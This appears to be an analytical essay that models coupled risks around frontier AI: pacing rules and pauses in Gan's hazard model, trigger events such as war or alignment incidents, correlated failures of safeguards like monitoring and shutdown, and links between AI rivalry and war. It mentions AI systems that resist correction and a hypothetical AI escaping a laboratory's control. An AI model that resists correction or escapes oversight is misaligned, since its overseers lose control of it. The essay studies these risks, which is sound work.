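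At a safety-research productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. The paper compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure assumes the higher, fitted productivity. At 0.69, Gan's formulas put the full-speed risk at about 88 percent. At the fitted productivity, the fair comparison is 2 percent under the policy against 75 percent at full speed. The policy also deprives customers of all AI services for the first 30 months.

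The result depends on safety knowledge from early models still working on later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost as capability rises, the policy would need productivity slightly above the fitted value. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, although at full speed the state hazard is still 0.6 a month at that point. If it continued and fell by only 8.3 percent a month, it would add about 6.9 to the cumulative hazard, making catastrophe almost certain. Gan considers versions with continuing danger, but rescales their hazards to keep the full-speed total at 75 percent. Growiec and Prettner take late dangers seriously because an AI whose goals suit humanity at first could later cause unforeseen harm and resist correction.

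Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, says that all of these magnitudes come from judgments, not measurements. Gan treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25 percent. The main paper cites surveys of AI researchers whose medians are 5 to 10 percent. The productivity limits of 0.57 and 0.69 are the same for all these starting points, but only because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

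The main model also leaves out the rival country and any war with it, using a fixed limit on delay in place of the rival. The hazard covers only loss of control, and nothing that happens during takeoff can suddenly change it.

### Which ways of slowing down reduce the hazard?

The AI Futures Project lists four ways to pace a leading company. Besides the cap on monthly risk described earlier, it suggests a temporary pause with all computing power serving customers, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research (70 and 25 percent in its example), and a rule that AI research must use models about nine months old. Gan adjusts each rule so that it delays progress by at most a year, and adds a pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. Full speed has a 75 percent risk in both columns:

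| Rule | Change in risk, fitted productivity | Change in risk, a quarter of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | -58.6 points | -15.3 points |
| Pause, freed computing power to safety | -54.8 points | -20.8 points |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | -12.3 points | -6.4 points |
| Cap on monthly hazard | -10.5 points | +24.5 points |
| Older models for AI research | -6.8 points | +12.1 points |

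In this simulation, a cap on the hazard rate can raise the total risk because the laboratory slows down only when it reaches the cap. By then its models are dangerous, and it may spend many months just under the cap. If that period is long enough, the cumulative hazard can be larger even though the hazard rate is lower. Learn-then-replay stays under the same cap with far less risk because the laboratory waits while its models are still weak.

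A laboratory could also fund safety research from its customers' share without slowing progress. In Gan's paper on the allocation of computing power, this could cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14, if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff. In the paper on racing, which adds competition between companies, three laboratories finish takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and reduce the risk from 75 to about 4 percent. Each laboratory hurries because it gains from finishing first but bears only part of the resulting danger.

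### Adding a trigger event

Gan's hazard curve has no trigger events, so this illustration adds one with an invented multiplier. Suppose a war or an alignment incident doubles the hazard rate from the capability midpoint onwards. Without the trigger, the cumulative hazard is 0.347 before the midpoint and 1.040 after it. Doubling the second part gives a total of 2.426, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 91.2 percent.

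If the full-speed risk is 5 percent instead, the same doubling raises the probability of catastrophe to 8.6 percent. If it is 25 percent, the probability rises to 39.6 percent. The increase from 5 percent is only 3.6 percentage points, but it makes catastrophe 1.7 times as likely. When the full-speed risk is 75 percent, the doubling cuts the 25 percent chance of survival by almost two thirds.

The date of the trigger event matters as much as its size. If an event at time s multiplies the hazard by k for the rest of the period, the extra cumulative hazard is

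(k - 1) × A(s)

where A(s) is the cumulative hazard that was still to come at time s. An event that comes when little hazard remains does little harm, however large its multiplier seems. The next table compares a doubling on Gan's curve with a doubling of a constant hazard that also gives 75 percent over 18 months.

| Month of the trigger event | Share of hazard still ahead on Gan's curve | Catastrophe, Gan's curve | Catastrophe, constant hazard |
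|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 97% | 93.5% | 90.1% |
| 12 | 89% | 92.7% | 84.3% |
| 15.1 | 75% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| 17 | 48% | 87.1% | 76.9% |

On Gan's curve, delaying the event from the first day to the end of the first year helps very little, because almost 90 percent of the hazard is still to come, but in the last three months each week of delay matters. An event in month 17 would have to multiply the hazard by about 2.6 to do as much harm as an event that doubles it at the midpoint. A diplomat who could postpone a war by a year would therefore need to know how far AI development will have progressed by the end of that year.

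The size of the multiplier depends on what the event damages. A permanent doubling of the hazard means losing 0.69 of Gan's units of safety knowledge, or about eight months of ordinary safety research. A war might cause this loss by scattering research teams or by making companies drop the methods those teams developed. If the war only stopped new safety research at the midpoint, the hazard would rise gradually and be 29 percent higher at the end of takeoff than otherwise. The total risk would then be about 80 percent, not 91 percent.

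These calculations keep the pace of development fixed. A war could also speed it up by making governments hurry, which would leave less time for safety research, or slow it down by destroying data centres.

### Effects that fade

Some damage is temporary. For example, governments may skip the usual tests to rush AI into military use during a crisis, then restore them a few months later. If the extra hazard fades, the modeler multiplies (k - 1) by a factor that shrinks with the time since the event. Self-exciting processes, in which each event raises the chance of more events for a while, use the same kind of decay.

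A simple case is a doubling that lasts exactly three months. On Gan's curve:

| Months with a doubled hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| 0 to 3 | 75.4% |
| 6 to 9 | 76.0% |
| 12 to 15 | 79.1% |
| 15 to 18 | 91.2% |

A trigger event that does lasting damage is most dangerous when it happens early, because more of the hazard lies ahead. If the damage fades, an early event is almost harmless and a late one is very dangerous. Two analysts who agree on the multiplier but expect different speeds of recovery could therefore disagree about whether to prevent a war now or prepare for one later.

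Fast repair also reduces the risk of catastrophe far more just before the dangerous stretch than at most other times. After a trigger event in month 12, the probability of catastrophe is 92.7 percent if the damage is permanent and 79.1 percent if it is repaired by month 15.

### A pause after an incident

A company might respond to an alignment incident by pausing development. Step hazard then stops, because nobody is training a stronger model. State hazard continues, because the existing models are still there. Gan expresses the value of a short pause, per month, as

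v = mA - w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the current models. The pause lowers the total risk only if mA is larger than w. At the start of takeoff, w is tiny and a month of waiting saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Near the end, the current models are dangerous and little hazard remains to be reduced. With safety research at its usual share of computing power, a pause that starts after month 15.9 makes catastrophe more likely.

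An incident that doubles the hazard doubles both A and w. It therefore doubles what a well-timed pause saves, but it does not move the date after which pausing backfires. Take the incident at the midpoint again, followed at once by a six-month pause, after which the laboratory resumes exactly where it stopped:

| Response to the incident | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 91.2% |
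| Pause, nobody learns anything about safety | 95.3% |
| Pause, all computing power to customers | 91.9% |
| Pause, usual amount of safety research | 87.6% |
| Pause, freed computing power to safety research | 75.7% |

The most productive pause almost undoes the damage from the incident, while the least productive one adds to it. The pause that serves only customers falls in between because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. The company might make the same announcement in all four cases.

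In practice, the laboratory would have more computing power after the pause and could go faster than before. Gan finds that even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would later spend less time at each dangerous level. Without safety progress, a year's pause that starts after month 12.8 would raise the risk. The calculation assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, a pause followed by such progress could do harm.

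Delaying a pause can lower the risk more than starting it immediately. If stronger models made safety research up to three times as productive, and half of early knowledge became obsolete over takeoff, the best time to start a year-long pause would be month 9.2. Starting then would lower the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for starting immediately.

### The other routes keep running

Other risks continue while AI development is paused. Criminals can still misuse existing models, and countries can still go to war. In the running example, a year of waiting carries a hazard of 0.001 from irreversible war and about a 2 percent chance of a survivable trigger event. If the remaining AI hazard is 1 and such an event would double it, the possibility of a trigger event during that year adds about 0.02 to the expected cumulative hazard, twenty times as much as irreversible war does. A year of ordinary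 safety research at Gan's fitted productivity would cut the remaining AI hazard from 1 to about 0.36, so the danger of war is a strong reason not to wait only if safety research achieves very little.

McAleese makes this comparison for existential risks in general. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he puts the state risks from nature, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at a total of only about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, waiting a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

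The risk from other new technologies is a stronger argument against delay, since a safe superintelligence might help humanity control them. McAleese puts their combined risk, mostly from engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. He concludes that hurrying could be right if the 8 percent is too low. But a year's delay exposes the world to only a year's share of that risk, or about 0.08 percentage points if it is spread evenly. By McAleese's own test, waiting is still better, because a year of delay removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. This would change if one of these technologies were about to arrive, or if another year of safety research reduced the risk by much less than a percentage point. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. He also leaves out the state hazard of existing AI systems,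 which was easier to ignore in 2022.

A rival also keeps developing AI during a one-sided pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds to the model a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, this follower would need twelve months to catch up. If both countries agree to pause, computing power still grows, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. After two years, the follower could reach the level where the leader paused in 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to respond. If only the leader accepts a cap on monthly hazard, it becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the overall probability of one rises because the rival can catch up just when the systems are most dangerous.

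## In what other ways can one failure be linked to the next?

In the running example, a trigger event moves the world into a state where catastrophe is more likely. Failures can also cluster in time for other reasons. When one safeguard fails, the others may have to do its work. One outside event may disable several safeguards at once, or one incident may set off a burst of similar ones. A hidden condition may also make many kinds of failure likely without any of them causing another. These mechanisms call for different precautions.

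### Load sharing

Suppose that catastrophe requires k safeguards to fail, such as a company's monitoring, its outside evaluators, a government inspectorate and the means to shut a system down. In the load-sharing model of Kvam and Peña, every component starts with the failure rate r(t). After the first failure the rate for each survivor becomes γ₁r(t), after the second it becomes γ₂r(t), and so on. If the components divide a constant load equally, then after j failures

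γⱼ = k/(k - j)

because k - j components now carry what k carried before. Freund's model, described earlier, covers the case of two components. With four, the multiplier is 4/3 after one failure, 2 after two and 4 after three.

Under this rule the total failure rate stays at k × r until nothing is left, so the average wait for the last failure is the same as for the first. If four safeguards each have an invented failure rate of 0.02 a year, the chance that all four fail within 20 years is 7.9 percent with load sharing and 1.2 percent if they are independent. The earlier figures for two safeguards were 19.1 and 10.9 percent. Going from two to four therefore cuts the risk by a factor of nine if the safeguards are independent, but only by a factor of 2.4 if they share a load.

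The load can spread unevenly. In some composite materials, a broken fibre passes its load mainly to its neighbours. Likewise, if a company dissolves the team that tests its models, the extra work may fall on the company's own monitoring staff and hardly affect government inspectors.

Kvam and Peña developed a way to estimate the multipliers from repeated observations of the same kind of system, and tried it on basketball. They treated three star players of the Boston Celtics as the system and a player's second personal foul as a failure, since coaches usually take him off for a while after it. Over 28 games, they estimated that the foul rate of the remaining players changed by a factor of 1.091 after the first failure and 0.998 after the second. Under a constant load, the factors would have been 1.5 and 3. The data did not provide sufficient evidence of any change, even with 28 observations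 of the same system.

### Common shocks

Two safeguards can also fail at the same moment. A cyberattack might disable a company's monitoring and the government's communications together, or two monitoring systems built on the same AI model might share a flaw. The statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a model of such *common shocks* in 1967. Shocks that destroy only the first component arrive at rate λ₁, shocks that destroy only the second at rate λ₂, and shocks that destroy both at rate λ₁₂. The probability that the first component survives beyond time s and the second beyond time t is

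exp(-λ₁s - λ₂t - λ₁₂ max(s, t))

The last term contains the later of the two times because no common shock must arrive before then. *Reliability Applications of a Bivariate Exponential Distribution* uses the model to study systems of two units. It derives how long such a system lasts before both units have failed and how many units work in the long run, and compares the results with those for independent units.

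Suppose two safeguards each fail at a rate of 0.02 a year, and common shocks cause a quarter of each one's failures. Then λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.015 and λ₁₂ = 0.005.

| | Independent | Constant shared load | Common shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail within 1 year | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.52% |
| Both fail within 20 years | 10.9% | 19.1% | 15.6% |
| At least one fails within 20 years | 55.1% | 55.1% | 50.3% |

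Common shocks make a double failure in the first year 13 times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently. The average time until both have failed falls only from 75 years to 71, so an engineer who looked only at average lifetimes would miss the danger. Load sharing usually leaves time after the first failure to repair the failed safeguard or support the other, but a common shock leaves no such time, so the remedy is to make the safeguards less alike.

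The bottom row matters if either failure alone is enough for catastrophe. In that case, common shocks lower the total risk because they make the failures overlap more often. In the eight-state model, a common shock would be a direct transition from the baseline to a state such as MW. That model's table left out these transitions.

### Self-exciting events

A misuse event may inspire imitators or show other people a method that works. In a *Hawkes process*, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, each event raises the rate of further events, and the increase then fades. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, use such a process for the arrival of cyberattacks. If the rate starts at a background level α, it is

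λ(t) = α + β Σ exp(-ξ(t - τᵢ))

where the sum runs over the dates τᵢ of all past events. Each event makes the rate jump by β, and ξ determines how fast the jump fades. Adding up the extra rate from one event over all later time gives the *branching ratio*, the average number of further events that one event directly causes:

n = β/ξ

Those events cause n² more on average, which cause n³ more, and so on. If n is below 1, the expected size of the whole cluster, including the first event, is

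1 + n + n² + n³ + ... = 1/(1 - n)

and the long-run rate of events is α/(1 - n). If n is 1 or more, the expected size is infinite.

As an invented example, suppose misuse events have a background rate of 2 a year, and each event initially raises the rate by 3 a year, with half of that increase fading within six weeks (ξ = 6). The branching ratio is then 0.5, the average cluster has two events, and the long-run rate is 4 a year. About 61 percent of clusters consist of a single event, while 8 percent have five or more, so someone who had seen only a few misuse events could easily conclude that they do not spread. After an event, the expected rate takes twelve weeks rather than six to fall halfway back to its long-run level, because imitators can prompt further imitation.

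Reducing contagion helps most when there is a lot of it. Cutting the branching ratio from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected cluster size, from 10 to 5, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it only from 1.25 to 1.11.

Callegaro and colleagues illustrate the process with a simulation in which β is 9 and ξ is 15, which implies a branching ratio of 0.6 and clusters of 2.5 attacks on average. They cite earlier studies as evidence that real attacks behave this way. One found contagious behaviour in threats to key internet services, using data from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity organisation. Another used data breach records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and found that Hawkes models represent the dependence between breaches more realistically than Poisson models, in which past events do not affect the rate.

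These results are good evidence that attacks cluster, but weaker evidence that one attack causes the next. When a software vulnerability becomes public, many attackers may exploit it without knowing about one another. A third study that Callegaro and colleagues cite accounts for the publication of vulnerabilities with a two-phase Hawkes model.

Knowing that attacks cluster helps a company decide when to spend money on security, whatever causes the clustering. In the numerical results of Callegaro and colleagues, a policy that adjusts spending after each attack does significantly better than a fixed policy or one based on a Poisson model.

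### Hidden common causes

Commercial pressure might make companies careless about both misuse and alignment, so that incidents of both kinds become more frequent. If nobody can measure this pressure, the incidents may seem to cause one another. Statisticians call such an unobserved influence *frailty*, and represent it by a random multiplier Z that applies to several hazard rates at once:

hazard rate of event i = Z × hᵢ(t)

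For any given value of Z the events are independent, so this is not coupling in the sense used here. An observer who doesn't know Z has to average over its possible values. If an event has cumulative hazard H when Z is 1, its probability is

P = 1 - E[exp(-ZH)]

where E stands for the average over Z.

Uncertainty about a rate matters even for a single event. Suppose the hazard rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019 a year. The probability of catastrophe within 50 years is 4.9 percent at the lower rate and 61.3 percent at the higher rate, or 33.1 percent on average. A modeler who used the average rate of 0.01 would get 39.3 percent, which is too high because each equal increase in the rate adds less to the probability than the one before. If 50 years pass without a catastrophe, the chance that the rate is the higher one falls from 50 to 29 percent, and the expected hazard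 rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0062 a year.

With two failures, the chance that both occur depends on whether the uncertainty about their rates is shared. If each failure's rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the two rates could be high or low independently of each other, or a hidden cause could make both high or both low.

| Over 50 years | Rates vary separately | Rates vary together |
|---|---|---|
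| At least one failure | 55.2% | 47.3% |
| Both failures | 11.0% | 18.9% |

If either failure alone would be a catastrophe, the hidden cause lowers the total risk, because the two failures tend to happen together. Someone who estimates the risk of each route separately and assumes independence may therefore overstate the total, even if every estimate is reasonable. If catastrophe requires both failures, the hidden cause raises the risk considerably.

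A hidden cause and contagion may operate together. Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026), in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, model malware that spreads between firms like an infectious disease, with infection rates that vary randomly with conditions. Each part of a firm has a hazard rate that depends on these conditions and on how far the malware has spread, and it can also be infected by a sister company. They applied the model to the LockBit ransomware attacks of May to July 2024 and to an insurer's portfolio of 2,929 firms in the Paris region. In the model, there was a 50 percent probability that the insurer would have to cover losses of up to two days of revenue over a 100-day incident.

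### When does preventing the first failure help?

Preventing the first event makes the second less likely only if the first is a cause. A small change to the running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one world in six is reckless, with 0.12 trigger events and 0.03 catastrophes a year on average, while the other five have neither. Trigger events do no damage, and nobody can tell beforehand which kind of world this is.

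| | Trigger events cause danger | Trigger events only reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger event rate at the start | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Catastrophe rate at the start | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Catastrophe rate after a trigger event | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Catastrophe within 20 years | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| The same, if someone prevents every trigger event | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The rates in the top three rows are the same in both columns, so an analyst who knew only these rates would recommend preventing trigger events in both cases. In the right-hand column, preventing them would achieve nothing and would remove a warning from which people could learn that they live in a reckless world.

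An observer of one world could tell the two cases apart only by waiting many years. After 20 years with neither a trigger event nor a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is still 0.005 in the left-hand case. In the right-hand case it has fallen to about 0.0003, because a reckless world would probably have had a trigger event by then.

A trigger event justifies more caution in both cases, because the hazard rate after it is 0.03 in each. If an AI system escapes a laboratory's control and engineers recapture it, regulators should expect more danger whether the escape did damage or only exposed bad practice. But if it only exposed bad practice, a stronger barrier that prevents the next escape may leave the dangerous practice in place.

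### A model of 50 global risks

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015) is the most ambitious attempt to separate spontaneous failures from failures that spread, though it does not concern AI. It is based on the World Economic Forum's 2013 Global Risks Report, for which more than a thousand experts helped assess 50 risks, from water shortages and cyberattacks to financial crises and terrorism.

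Each risk is either active or inactive, and the model moves in monthly steps. An inactive risk can switch on by itself or because a linked risk is active, and an active risk can switch off again. The paper compares this to a city where some houses catch fire on their own and others catch it from their neighbours. The model has no absorbing state, so it covers crises that end but has no state that represents catastrophe.

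The experts scored how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, from 1 to 5, and Szymanski and colleagues converted the scores to a number L between 0 and 1. A score of 3 becomes 0.5. As Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, set out the equations, three parameters then determine all the monthly probabilities:

| Event in one month | Probability |
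|---|---|
| An inactive risk switches on by itself | 1 - (1 - L)^α |
| One particular active neighbour switches it on | 1 - (1 - L)^β |
| An active risk stays active | 1 - (1 - L)^γ |

A risk with m active neighbours switches on with probability 1 - (1 - L)^(α + βm). This corresponds to a hazard rate of -(α + βm) ln(1 - L), so each active neighbour adds the same amount to the hazard. In the terms used earlier for two trigger events, the neighbours' effects add rather than multiply.

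To estimate the parameters, Szymanski and colleagues built a history of the 50 risks from news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia. They marked each risk as active or inactive for each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012, which gave 7,800 entries. They then used *maximum likelihood estimation*, which chooses the parameter values that make the recorded history most probable. With a decade as the unit of time, these values were α = 0.365, β = 0.14 and γ = 427.

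Each active neighbour therefore raises a risk's hazard rate by 38 percent of its spontaneous rate (0.14/0.365). For a risk with L = 0.5, the chance of switching on within ten years is 22 percent if no neighbour is ever active and 52 percent if five neighbours are active throughout. Once on, it stays on for about a year on average. The researchers also tested whether other risks affect recovery, and their best estimate was zero effect.

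The recorded history is about 90 times as probable under the best model with links as under the best model without them, a difference that is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Without links, α has to rise to 0.91 to explain the same history, so many failures that count as spread in the linked model would otherwise count as spontaneous.

In long simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active at any time in the model with links and 10.75 in the model without them. This gap understates the effect of the links, because the model without them has a higher spontaneous rate, which partly makes up for their absence. Cutting every link in the fitted network while leaving α at 0.365 would bring the average below 10.75.

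Szymanski and colleagues also calculated how many other risks each risk would activate if it alone were active. Severe income disparity ranked first, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances and rising greenhouse gas emissions. Cyberattacks were likely to start by themselves but activated few other risks. The ranking depends heavily on the experts' original scores, since sorting the risks by likelihood alone changes only one of the top five. In the model, a risk with a high score also stays active longer, so it has more time to activate others.

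### How far can expert-drawn links be trusted?

The experts were good at judging overall likelihood. Szymanski and colleagues found that treating the experts' likelihood score, L, directly as the probability that a risk switches on within ten years fits almost as well as the best model without links between risks. But the score combines spontaneous failures with failures that spread, and the experts could not separate them. Separating them requires fitting the model's parameters to the historical record.

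The links are based on little information. The Forum asked its experts to choose a few pairs of global risks that were "the most strongly connected". Szymanski and colleagues counted two risks as linked if even one expert had named the pair. This produced 515 links, so each risk was linked to about 21 others on average. Taking into account how many experts had chosen each pair did not improve the model's fit. The links have no direction, and all the active risks linked to a given risk affect it equally. An expert might pair war with cyberattacks because wars cause cyberattacks, because cyberattacks cause wars, or because bad relations between countries lead to both.

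The tests do not rule out that last possibility, a hidden common cause. They mainly compare a model with links between risks to one in which the risks are entirely independent. A period of worldwide political tension could make many risks active together, and the model with links would then fit better even if no risk had affected another.

The way researchers code the history can also create links between risks. Niu and colleagues extended the record to the end of 2016, with 62 risks and 12,648 entries. They describe "failure of global governance" as close in scope to "interstate conflict", because it includes the inability to resolve wars and political tensions, so the two risks will tend to be active together by definition. Some of their dates are also debatable. They treat the "War on Terror" as ending in 2007, when the British government stopped using the term. Where they had only yearly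 figures, as for deforestation, they used each year's figure for all twelve months.

In another comparison that favours links, Niu and colleagues report that the observed number of active risks always stayed within 1.82 standard deviations of the linked model's average, compared with 2.67 for the independent model. This may be partly because the linked model's predictions are more spread out, so the same gap from the average amounts to fewer standard deviations. In simulations by Szymanski and colleagues, the standard deviation was 3.7 risks with links and 2.7 without.

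Even if the model is right, the split between spontaneous and spreading failures is hard to estimate. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues tested this in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (2017), using simulated fires in artificial cities where they knew the true parameters. A fire looks the same whether it started inside the house or next door, so an estimate of α that is too high can make up for an estimate of β that is too low. Both had larger errors than the other parameters. With 56 houses and 6,400 time steps, the typical error was about 7 percent for α and 3 percent for β. Errors shrank with the square root of the record's length, so halving them took a record four times as long.

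Niu and colleagues estimate that the error in the activation parameter for the global risks is at most 20 percent. They got this figure from simulations that assume the model is correct, after discarding the third of the results with the largest errors. The figure also applies to a weighted combination of α and β, so it does not limit the error in their relative sizes. *Heuristic assessment of choices for risk network control* extends the model with inputs that represent interventions on particular risks. Anyone using the extended model to choose between preventing one crisis and isolating others from it would rely on those relative sizes.

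### Chains of disasters

*Exploring the Space of Possibilities in Cascading Disasters with Catastrophe Dynamics* (Mignan and Wang, 2020) takes its links from recorded sequences of events instead of expert opinion. It uses 29 historical disasters to identify which of 19 types of event had triggered which others. These links have a direction, unlike those in the global risk network. In Hurricane Katrina, for instance, a storm surge broke levees, the flooding cut power to mobile phone stations, rescue and medical care became scarce, and looting followed.

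Mignan and Wang put the links in a matrix A, whose entries are the probabilities that one type of event directly triggers another. The expected number of times that a disaster starting with event i reaches event j is then an entry of

(I - A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + ...

which is the cluster size 1/(1 - n) of a Hawkes process, extended to several types of event. The chain has an absorbing state, but here it means that the disaster has died out. Two types of event amplified disasters most: failures of networks such as transport, electricity and communications, and interruptions to business. Many different disasters lead to them, and they lead to many others. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would start in the middle of this web instead of at its edge.

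Mignan and Wang recorded only whether a link exists, because estimating the probabilities would take large databases that are rarely available. They also left out existential risks and any event that makes another less likely. They chose their disasters partly for their rich or unusual chains of events, so their list doesn't show how often a storm or a blackout causes no further events.

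## Does one AI failure in fact raise the danger of another?

Mignan and Wang could take their links from disasters that had already happened. No AI catastrophe has happened, so we can't count how many followed a war, and the evidence for AI concerns earlier steps. For example, officials may cut back testing when they feel threatened, a government may mistake an accident for an attack, or a company may become more careful after its systems misbehave. We need a further argument to connect any of these to the hazard rate of catastrophe, and for most links there is a reasonable case for the opposite effect.

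### From war to loss of control

A government that fears losing a war has reasons to use AI systems before anyone has tested them properly, since testing could delay them until they are too late to help. It also has reasons to keep its work secret, which shuts out researchers and journalists who might notice a problem. Once soldiers depend on a poorly understood system, withdrawing it may lead to deaths, so the government could keep tolerating such systems after the war out of habit.

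The clearest evidence of haste is the January 2026 memorandum quoted earlier, in which the Department of War (2026) tells staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and may waive any requirement not in statute. The newest AI models must reach users within 30 days of public release, and this will be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which would override restrictions that AI companies place on their own models. Hegseth, as quoted by Air University, said that barriers such as testing now count as "operational risks", although the purpose of testing is to find such risks.

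These orders do not show that anyone fielded a dangerous system. The hazard of permanently losing control probably depends more on how companies train new models than on how the military uses finished ones. A very large customer that rewards speed might also influence training, but that is a guess.

But the United States was not at war with China when Hegseth issued the memorandum, so rivalry alone seems enough to produce some wartime attitudes. If much of the haste is already there before a war, the war adds less than argued, and the peacetime baseline is more dangerous than it looks.

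*Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats international tension as a risk factor even when no war follows. Its best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing such weapons for decades in search of a military advantage. It never used them in combat, but accidental releases of biological agents from research facilities killed dozens of people. This is probably the closest historical parallel to the whole chain from rivalry through secrecy to an accident with a dangerous technology. But it is only one case, and nobody knows how many accidents would have happened with less international tension.

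In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, political scientist Denise Garcia argues that competition between states could lead them to deploy military AI before testing it enough. She adds that a system may do well in tests but behave unpredictably when an enemy feeds it manipulated data. War makes both problems worse. But her examples are mostly battlefield systems that help commanders choose targets or plan operations, and the failures she describes are errors and escalation rather than a permanent loss of human control. She also reports supporters' view that these systems could improve accuracy and reduce casualties.

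There are also reasons to expect the opposite effect. Generals want weapons that obey orders, and an AI system that ignores its operators endangers its own side first. A war could also destroy chip factories or cut countries off from them, which would slow the development of stronger models. Both arguments are plausible, but neither has much more evidence than the argument about haste.

### Would the survivors of a nuclear war be more careful?

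Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the LessWrong essay on nuclear war discussed at the start, reached his view of the aftermath by asking whether a nuclear war could be good on balance because it would stop humanity before it built something worse. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because enough people and technology would survive for AI development to resume, and the fearful survivors would be in more of a hurry.

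The commenter who suggested that survivors might be more cautious questioned only the claim about fear and haste. They thought such scenarios were so hard to reason about that AI progress could be either faster or slower.

Cotton-Barratt replied that he was not very confident about any of it. He distinguished apparent accidents from nuclear war. He also suggested that the survivors might create a meaningful world government to avoid repeating history, a different protective outcome that he considered somewhat more plausible. This is a large concession, because a world government could end the race between countries.

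The disagreement seems to be about whom or what the survivors would blame. People who blame the enemy will want better weapons, while people who blame the technology may want less of it. But the cause of a nuclear war might be unclear. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after its pilot made a navigation error. As 80,000 Hours recounts, Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. If this had started a war, some survivors would have called it an accident and others an act of aggression.

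After the crisis, fear led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct line between their governments in 1963, a sensible precaution against accidental war. But both governments also kept building up their arsenals, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 by 1986. A modeler who wants a hazard multiplier for war should therefore consider values above and below 1, and perhaps different values for a war that looks deliberate and one that looks like a mistake.

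### From AI progress to war

Most of Cotton-Barratt's essay is about the reverse link, from rapid AI progress to war. AI progress could steadily raise the rate at which wars happen, though it is not a trigger event because it has no single date. He bases his argument on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why states fight even though war is wasteful. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes the underlying model as a choice between two ways of dividing resources. The parties can agree on shares, or they can fight for a chance of taking everything, though fighting harms both.

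Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. War is then worth 40 to each country, so both prefer any agreement that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon identified three things that can prevent such an agreement.

The first is a *commitment problem*. If one country's AI is improving so fast that the country would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war next year, war would then be worth 70 to it. It would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave its rival at most 30. The rival does better by fighting now, which is worth 40 to it. Both would prefer an agreement that the rising country take only half, this year and every year after, but nothing would force it to keep the agreement once it was stronger.

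States can also have *private information* about their own strength. If each country believes it would win with 70 percent probability, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both 60. The third obstacle is an *indivisible stake*, a prize the parties cannot split.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that rapid AI progress would worsen the first two problems. States mostly keep their promises because others can punish them if they do not. A country far enough ahead in AI might no longer fear punishment, and rivals who foresaw this might start a war before then. New technology could also favour attackers in general, or make it possible to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Faster progress would also give states more secrets. A country may be unable to demonstrate a new weapon on a small scale without giving its rivals a chance to learn from it and respond. A state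 might also go to war because it wrongly believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead.

He agrees with Fearon that indivisible stakes rarely cause wars, but thinks AI might create new ones, such as sole control of the most powerful AI system. He also expects leaders to make more mistakes, because they would be under stress and have no similar period to learn from. Finally, he expects more national pride, which narrows the range of agreements a country will accept.

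War could also become less likely. 80,000 Hours lists four reasons some researchers think major wars have become rarer since 1945: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growing trade, and international institutions. AI need not weaken all of these. Cotton-Barratt hopes that trusted AI tools could help leaders understand their situation and negotiate, but he expects the danger to rise before such tools are good enough and trusted. One commenter thought such tools could also raise the risk of conflict, because a government might build an AI that shares its leaders' biases and gives them rational advice based on irrational premises.

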